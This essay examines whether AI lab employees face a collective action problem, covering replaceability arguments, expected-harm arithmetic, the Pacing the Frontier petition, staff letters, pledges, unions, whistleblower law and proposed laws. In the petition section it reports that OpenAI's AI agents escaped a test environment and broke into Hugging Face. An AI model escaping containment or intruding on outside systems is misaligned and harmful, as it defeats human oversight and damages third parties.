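Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim notices any one person's part in it. In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concludes that each acts very wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such effects but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this "highly questionable". One of them is that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.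 This dispute matters less for AI, because each researcher adds a small chance of a catastrophe that everyone would notice.

The adviser took the 1/6,000 into account despite its size. They weighed it against what a safety-minded person could learn inside a lab and later use to make AI safer, and thought the benefit was likely to be much larger. That might be right, but the fraction alone doesn't support it.

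Parfit partly accepts the argument from replacement. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and knows that a fifth person would then take their place on the platform. They should save the ten, since the miners will survive either way. The good a person does is the difference between what happens if they act and what happens if they don't. By the same rule, taking a harmful job does less harm if somebody else would have taken it.

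But the rule seems to excuse too much if applied strictly. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. In 1984, Parfit held that both still acted wrongly because they belonged to a group that together killed him. On this view, a researcher can be wrong to take a dangerous job even if an equally good replacement was certain to take it. Parfit later took back this appeal to what groups do together in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He argued instead that what a person ought to do depends on the expected effects of their own act, given what they have reason to believe about everyone else.

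The two views give different answers only if the replacement is nearly certain. If $r$ is 0.9, a refusal prevents a tenth of the harm. The researcher whose share was 80,000 expected deaths would still prevent 8,000 by refusing, which a salary can hardly outweigh on either view. So replaceability reduces how wrong it is to take a harmful job, but seldom to zero.

Believing that someone else would take the job can also help make it true. If ten people are qualified for a job, each can honestly say that one of the other nine would take it, yet if all ten declined, it would stay empty. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who described a similar mood at the labs to Time, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own work as safely as they can.

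Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote the letter to ask lab employees to consider leaving. He rejects the claim that one country or company must build frontier AI first because it would behave better than the rest. He thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. If he is right, a win by the more careful lab would protect nobody. But whether a resignation slows the race still depends on who fills the job.

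### Taking a lab job to make AI safer

Some people join a lab hoping to make a catastrophe less likely. 80,000 Hours thinks that some lab jobs, such as research on controlling AI systems or preventing the theft of models, are among the most useful in the world for people who are good at them. Labs have stronger models, more computing power and more information than outsiders. But 80,000 Hours also says that the vast majority of lab jobs, including sales, marketing and human resources, mainly make the company more successful and bring powerful AI closer. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they feel very confident in the lab's leaders.

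In the game's terms, a good safety researcher might have a negative $c$. For example, one might add one in a million to the chance of catastrophe by making the lab's products more useful, and subtract three in a million by finding dangerous faults. Their work would leave everyone better off. However, some research has both effects. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made AI systems easier to control, but it also made them better products and arguably sped up the whole field.

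An applicant who argues that a replacement would have done the same harm must also ask whether the replacement would have done the same good. If a lab has plenty of excellent applicants for its safety team, the one it hires adds little and might do more good elsewhere, like the would-be rescuer in the mining example. But according to the guide, safety jobs can be very hard to fill because they require rare skills and a thorough understanding of the risks. If so, $r$ is low for these jobs, and most of the good and harm a hire does would not have happened without that person.

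In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes his decision to join Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He joined even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no lab has an adequate plan to prevent it. He does not believe the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justify the present risk. He writes that the only good reason for a lab to build it is that someone else might do so anyway.

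Carlsmith accepts, as a first guess, that a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But he thinks a person's particular work can outweigh this. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. One reader replied that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

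Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should shut down on the grounds that every lab in the race ought to do the same. He thinks not, because some competitors seem ready to continue whatever others do, and Anthropic's example can't influence them. This applies the replaceability argument to whole companies. It is a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a law that would stop every lab, and Carlsmith supports that kind of restraint.

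People with good intentions can also create a collective problem. Each safety researcher may do the most good at Anthropic, given where everybody else works, while the field ends up with too few people outside the company to check it. Carlsmith considers this a real concern but joined anyway, because he thought his particular work would be much more useful there.

Bengio grants that insiders can do good with the information and resources they have, but he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough. He wants people to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. Bengio has an obvious interest in recruiting people, but well-funded alternatives weaken the case that useful safety work requires a job at a frontier lab.

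On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer appeal to lab staff, points to influence that people have had from inside. For example, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. This kind of influence depends on being willing to leave, so the 2023 guide advises people in lab jobs to keep savings and friends outside the company and to avoid situations where quitting would be very hard.

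### When the loss falls on everyone else

If most of the harm falls on people outside the race, the racers may not have a collective action problem among themselves. Suppose that each person who joins a lab adds one in a million to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that people value their own lives at $10 million. Each joiner costs each living person $10. If 10,000 people join, they cost each living person $100,000, so a joiner who gains $5 million is still $4.9 million ahead.

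The condition for a collective action problem fails here, because $b$ is far greater than $Nc$. If the 10,000 joiners voted on an agreement to stay out, every one of them would vote against it out of self-interest. But about 8 billion other people lose $100,000 each and gain nothing, for a total loss of $800 trillion, compared with the joiners' total gain of $49 billion. Many people have far less money than Americans and would put a lower price on their own lives, but even if the average price were $100,000 instead of $10 million, the world's loss would be more than 160 times the joiners' gain.

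This is an externality on bystanders, and agreement among the racers would not fix it. The bystanders could in principle pay the racers to stop, since about $6 from each person on Earth would cover the $49 billion. But nobody can collect that from 8 billion people, and a fund that paid people not to join AI labs would attract too many applicants. Olson's problem of group size is far worse for the bystanders than for the racers, which is why the usual remedy is for governments to act on the bystanders' behalf.

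The racers would want an agreement for their own sake only if they thought the danger was very high. If each would gain $5 million by joining and values their own life at $10 million, they are better off all staying out only if the 10,000 of them would together add more than 50 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. For someone who cares about four relatives as much as about themselves, the threshold is 10 points. These thresholds apply to the risk that the joiners add, not the total risk from AI, some of which would exist without them.

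But an agreement does not have to keep people out of the labs. Staff could keep their jobs and most of their wealth while the labs all moved more slowly. If this cost each of them $500,000, it would be worth it even to someone who cared only about themselves, provided it reduced risk by more than five percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that delaying superintelligence by at least a few years to improve safety would probably serve even selfish people's interests. Some of his colleagues may agree, since many of them endorsed Coxon's warning. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this had not happened after earlier resignations.

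The race can therefore be both kinds of problem at once. Racers who think the danger is great would gain from a joint slowdown, but they would slow down less than the rest of the world would want. In this example, each racer would give up $500,000 to remove five percentage points of risk but not to remove one, although removing one would save 80 million lives in expectation.

### If faster AI does more good than harm

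If faster AI is good on balance, $c$ is negative for most people and there is no problem to solve. People who rush to join the labs then benefit most other people, whatever their motives.

This could be true if AGI saves many lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent half of these deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 30 million people, or just under 0.4% of everyone alive. For people alive today, getting it a year earlier would be worthwhile if doing so added less than about 0.4 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. If the race brings AGI forward by only five weeks, as in the earlier hiring illustration, it would save about 3 million people, and the added risk would have to be less than about 0.04 percentage points.

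People's interests differ a good deal on how much extinction risk to accept for faster AGI. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within a year might accept 2.5 percentage points of extra risk to get AGI a year sooner. A 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance should accept only 0.05 points. People who also count future generations would accept much less, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a year's delay would make little difference to their lives.

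Faster development could also be safer in some circumstances. 80,000 Hours explains that if researchers hold back while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, they may later use those chips to make very rapid progress, leaving less time to study each new system before the next one arrives. An unusually responsible lab might also reduce the danger by staying ahead of careless ones. But neither possibility is a reason to speed up every lab at once, as a general rush for jobs and shares would.

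A different objection is that private and social interests roughly align. The people who build AGI would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and they would be among the first to benefit if it went well, so they have good reason not to be reckless. Other pressures slow AI down. A politician who blocks a data centre wins votes from people who live nearby, while patients who might have had a new medicine a little sooner never learn of the delay. If such pressures are strong enough, AI could be advancing too slowly.

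Fear of death gives the people building AI a reason for restraint, but a weak one for any single employee. In the bystander example, each joiner causes $80 billion of expected harm and bears $10 of it. Lab leaders have much more influence over the total risk, so their own survival should matter more to their decisions. But they too consider only one life, or a few, rather than all 8 billion. Their interests would align with everyone else's only if their personal rewards from speed happened to match its benefits to the world.

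One way to test the objection is to look at what the labs ask governments to do. If lab leaders want everyone to slow down and race only because their rivals do, they should campaign for limits on all labs while continuing to race, which we should not expect if they are content with the present speed. For years they ran no such campaign, and that was a fair point in favour of the objection.

That changed in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei then spoke before the UN Security Council. Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his own and included the message "We need to slow down". He adds that companies are now asking for regulation.

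These statements count against the idea that the labs are happy with the speed of the race, but a company under public pressure can easily make them without acting on them. Bengio says the chief executives do not act like people who truly believe they have a choice. Better evidence would be a lab spending money and using political favours to push for a specific, binding limit that would reduce its own profits as well as its rivals'.

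## How lab employees have tried to act together

Labs pay top researchers so much because few people can do the work, and the same scarcity gives those researchers power over the labs. Suppose that losing one of them would cost a lab $20 million in delays and in higher pay for a successor. If the lab believes the researcher would otherwise leave, it should grant any request that costs it less than $20 million. An employee the lab can replace within a week has no such power. So the people who are hardest to replace have the most bargaining power, and their refusal would also slow the lab the most.

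In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave top researchers "enormous leverage" over their employers. Some also negotiated favourable vesting schedules. If their shares vest sooner, they can threaten to leave more credibly. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

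In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz expects lab employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise now. If AI takes over most research, a lab could let a dissatisfied researcher go with little effect on its work.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this kind of development.

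The petition's website listed 1,171 names at one point, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. They include Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, also signed. Mowshowitz reprints a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

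| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

By contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return. The comparison is imperfect because the petition's organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and the petition's figures are from its first day and include sales and office staff. Still, most people at the labs had not signed the petition, even though its request was mild.

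The request was mild. The signatories did not promise to stop work, turn down a project or give up any pay, so they could sign and still collect their shares. They also did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who leads policy work at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later. The signatories blamed competition between companies and countries for the speed of AI development, and did not mention competition among people for shares and jobs.

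OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the petition was partly a company position, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by signing it.

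Critics attacked the statement from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, was glad it existed but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He wanted them to ask for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Other critics saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards world tyranny. A reader of Mowshowitz's article objected that staff letters work when they pressure the staff's own managers, as in 2023, but this one was addressed to a government with little interest in international control.

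### What a list of names can change

Schulman gave a reason for signing that does not depend on the government. He thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose that six members of a ten-person research team would support a delay, but each would say so only if at least four others agreed. If none of them knows what the rest think, they all stay quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are content. Then a list of people who support the delay appears, with all six names on it. Each of the six can now see that five others agree, so they all speak up at the next meeting, even though nobody's opinion or pay has changed.

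Something like this may have happened in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation led employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI to post their fears under their own names. They might have done so without the petition, since Coxon's posts were a much stronger prompt.

Leaders' signatures may matter more than the total number of signatures, because a few lab chiefs can respond to one another in a way that thousands of researchers can't. But each chief first has to believe that the others would follow, and a signature that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of that. A chief scientist who had given up a bonus or postponed a training run would have been more convincing.

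### What researchers have won at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers have had some success in making demands of their own company. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

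The employees are judging their own influence, and OpenAI disagrees with them. A spokesperson said what the company sees in its own technology "ultimately drives" its policy positions. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now regarded as inevitable. Still, a source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates.

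All of these concessions concern politics. None of them required OpenAI to train a model more slowly, which would have cost it far more.

On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026). At least two worked on safety and alignment. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which also cites the Journal. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they broke company policy and "the trust essential to our work".

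All three had also posted about AI risk in the weeks before their dismissals. On September 11, Korbak wrote of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI did not cite these posts as a reason, and other employees who posted similar things seem to have kept their jobs. Outsiders can't check what information the three shared or whether OpenAI would have treated less critical employees the same way.

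Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct, colleagues may conclude from them that they can state an opinion in public but can't give outsiders the evidence behind it. A regulator or an independent researcher would need that evidence, since anybody can say that AI is dangerous.

### The letters in the Pentagon dispute

Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees tried to stop their companies from taking military work that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Nearly a thousand of their employees then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google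 and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

This was an attempt to make each lab harder to replace. If a competitor accepts the terms that Anthropic rejects, Anthropic loses a customer and the military still gets its surveillance tool. The military has fewer other suppliers if staff at every lab object. The demand was also easier to check than a request for tools to pace AI, because employees could see whether their company had signed a contract.

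OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Altman later admitted that it was rushed, as WrittenlyHub notes in *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Anthropic's researchers seem to have had more effect on their employer. Curi reports that they complicated its later efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. In both cases, the employees were arguing about how the military could use AI, and a lab can refuse a military contract without slowing work on its next model.

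### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

None of these letters committed its signatories to a significant sacrifice. One reason is that whoever makes the first sacrifice may be the only one to make it. A conditional pledge removes that risk because it takes effect only once a set number of people have signed.

Take the 10,000 candidates from the earlier game again. Each gains $5 million by joining a lab and costs every candidate $1,000 by doing so. Suppose that they can sign a pledge to stay out that binds only if at least 6,000 sign, that nobody outside the group would replace them, and that everyone who is not bound joins. One candidate then faces these outcomes:

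| Others who sign | This candidate signs | This candidate does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,999 | Loses $5,000,000 | Loses $5,000,000 |
| Exactly 5,999 | Loses $4,000,000 | Loses $5,000,000 |
| 6,000 | Loses $3,999,000 | Gains $1,000,000 |

If the pledge fails, signing costs nothing. Without the pledge, a candidate who stayed out while everyone else joined would have lost almost $10 million. A candidate whose signature brings the pledge into force is $1 million better off for signing. But if 6,000 others have already signed, a candidate does better by taking a job while they hold back. In a group of 10,000 strangers, hardly anyone can expect their signature to be the deciding one, so a purely selfish person would probably not sign.

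The pledge is more useful to people who are willing to do their part but don't want to be the only ones. It also suits small groups. If ten researchers who are hard to replace agree that their pledge takes effect only if all ten sign, nobody can leave the sacrifice to the others, but any one of them can block it. The more easily outsiders could fill the empty jobs, the more signatures the pledge would need.

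A neutral organisation could keep the names secret until the pledge reaches its threshold, so that a lab couldn't punish the first people to sign. The American nonprofit Callisto similarly keeps reports from survivors of sexual assault confidential, and acts when two people name the same perpetrator.

Enforcement is harder, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost any contract that stops people from working in a lawful profession. A court there would probably not hold anyone to a promise to stay out of AI, so the signatories would have to rely on trust and reputation. American libertarians once pledged to move to New Hampshire when 20,000 of them had signed. They reached that number in 2016, but five years later most still hadn't moved. Nobody appears to have tried a pledge with a threshold at a frontier lab.

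### Unions and strikes

A strike is collective and temporary, so it costs each employee much less than resigning. The engineer described earlier, whose shares had risen to $8 million, would lose $4 million by resigning after two years. Those shares vest at $2 million a year, so a two-week strike would cost the engineer about $77,000 of vesting, plus two weeks' salary, if the lab took everyone back afterwards. A union can also negotiate for people who would be afraid to object alone, and pay strikers from a common fund.

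American labour law gives only limited support to a strike over the speed of AI development. It protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it does not protect managers. A company has to negotiate with a recognised union about pay, hours and working conditions, but can usually refuse to negotiate about which products to make. A lab would argue that the size of its next training run is a product decision, and it might well win. Even in a lawful strike over pay, an employer may hire permanent replacements, so strikers, like individual objectors, need to be hard to replace.

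In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and a few resigned. Google let the contract expire. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google staff founded in 2021, represents too few employees to force the company to bargain with its workforce as a whole. In 2025, about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London sought to join a union, partly because they objected to military uses of their work.

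The most effective threat by staff at a frontier lab so far was the 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to quit, which helped to bring Sam Altman back within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs where they could continue the same work. People who threatened to quit because the work was too dangerous would need a different kind of employer, such as a university or nonprofit that could pay them to do something else. A strike at one lab could also help its rivals catch up unless the rivals' staff joined in.

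### Protection for whistleblowers

Legal protection lowers the expected cost of speaking. If an employee has $4 million in unvested shares and a 50% chance of dismissal after reporting a danger, the expected loss is $2 million. If a law led courts to restore the shares in half of these dismissals, the expected loss would fall to $1 million. That may be enough to persuade someone who was nearly willing to speak. The law would not cover the money employees lose if their report lowers the value of their shares.

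California has passed such a law for frontier labs. Since January 2026, it has barred large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may fall outside it. It doesn't list independent research groups as recipients, so an employee who sends one confidential documents can't count on this law for protection.

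Whistleblower laws work best when someone has broken a rule. Most dissent at the labs concerns training runs that are legal, and an official who receives a report about one may have no power to act. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees did not expose a larger share of frauds after Congress strengthened their protection in 2002.

Another approach is to give outsiders access, so that employees do not have to risk leaking. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's, who check whether it follows its own safety commitments and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the plan and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Evaluators with no shares in the lab have less to lose by reporting bad news, but if the lab can send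 them away, they still have a reason to soften their criticism.

### Rules that slow every lab

A law that limited all labs at once would change an individual employee's position most. Employees could keep their jobs and shares, and they would not have to worry about being replaced by someone less cautious, because any replacement would have to work under the same limit. As in the earlier example, a joint slowdown could be worth the sacrifice even to a selfish employee, who could not reduce the risk as much by acting alone.

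Labs can't simply agree on such limits among themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less, because companies often use such agreements to raise prices. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, mentioned antitrust as one difficulty with a coordinated slowdown. Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need the government's support.

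*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It ranks a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. The draft would let the government's AI testing centre make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the chips and other inputs they use. The centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

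The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. To become law, it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects this requirement to favour lighter rules because the administration wants to regulate AI as little as possible. Londono (2026) welcomes that outcome in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

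Money and foreign competition also make a legal limit harder to pass. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market's value depended on expectations about AI, so a law that disappointed investors would hurt many voters who don't work at labs. Opponents also fear that Chinese labs would catch up. A limit that applied only in America would put American labs in the same position as a person who decides not to join a lab while others do.

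### What has followed from the petition

By early December 2026, the US government had taken some steps toward what the signatories wanted, but it had not produced a working international system for pacing AI. The White House and China have arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The White House accord now has deadlines for four of its goals, but a Semafor report that Political Wire quotes in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding".

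The labs' leaders have publicly called for more than the petition did. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers were divided. On November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would limit the speed of development, including by making labs wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

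Anthropic has adopted a short version of that wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed training its next model. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* puts this delay at six weeks or more, and the wait that Amodei wants the law to require at 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is about as long as the five weeks that a 10% increase in researchers might save over three years in the earlier illustration. But Anthropic's researchers can work on other things in the meantime, so the postponement probably delays AI progress by less than it delays the training.

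Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes dangerously capable. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months, which Amodei thinks could be enough to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement.

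Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day it promised to slow down a little. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or been relieved that it wasn't longer. The rise made Anthropic's employees richer, so modest restraint need not cost them money. Investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the petition appeared, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed executives and politicians independently of the petition. Amodei gives two main reasons for wanting to slow down, which are the attack and the fact that AI has become much better at building AI.
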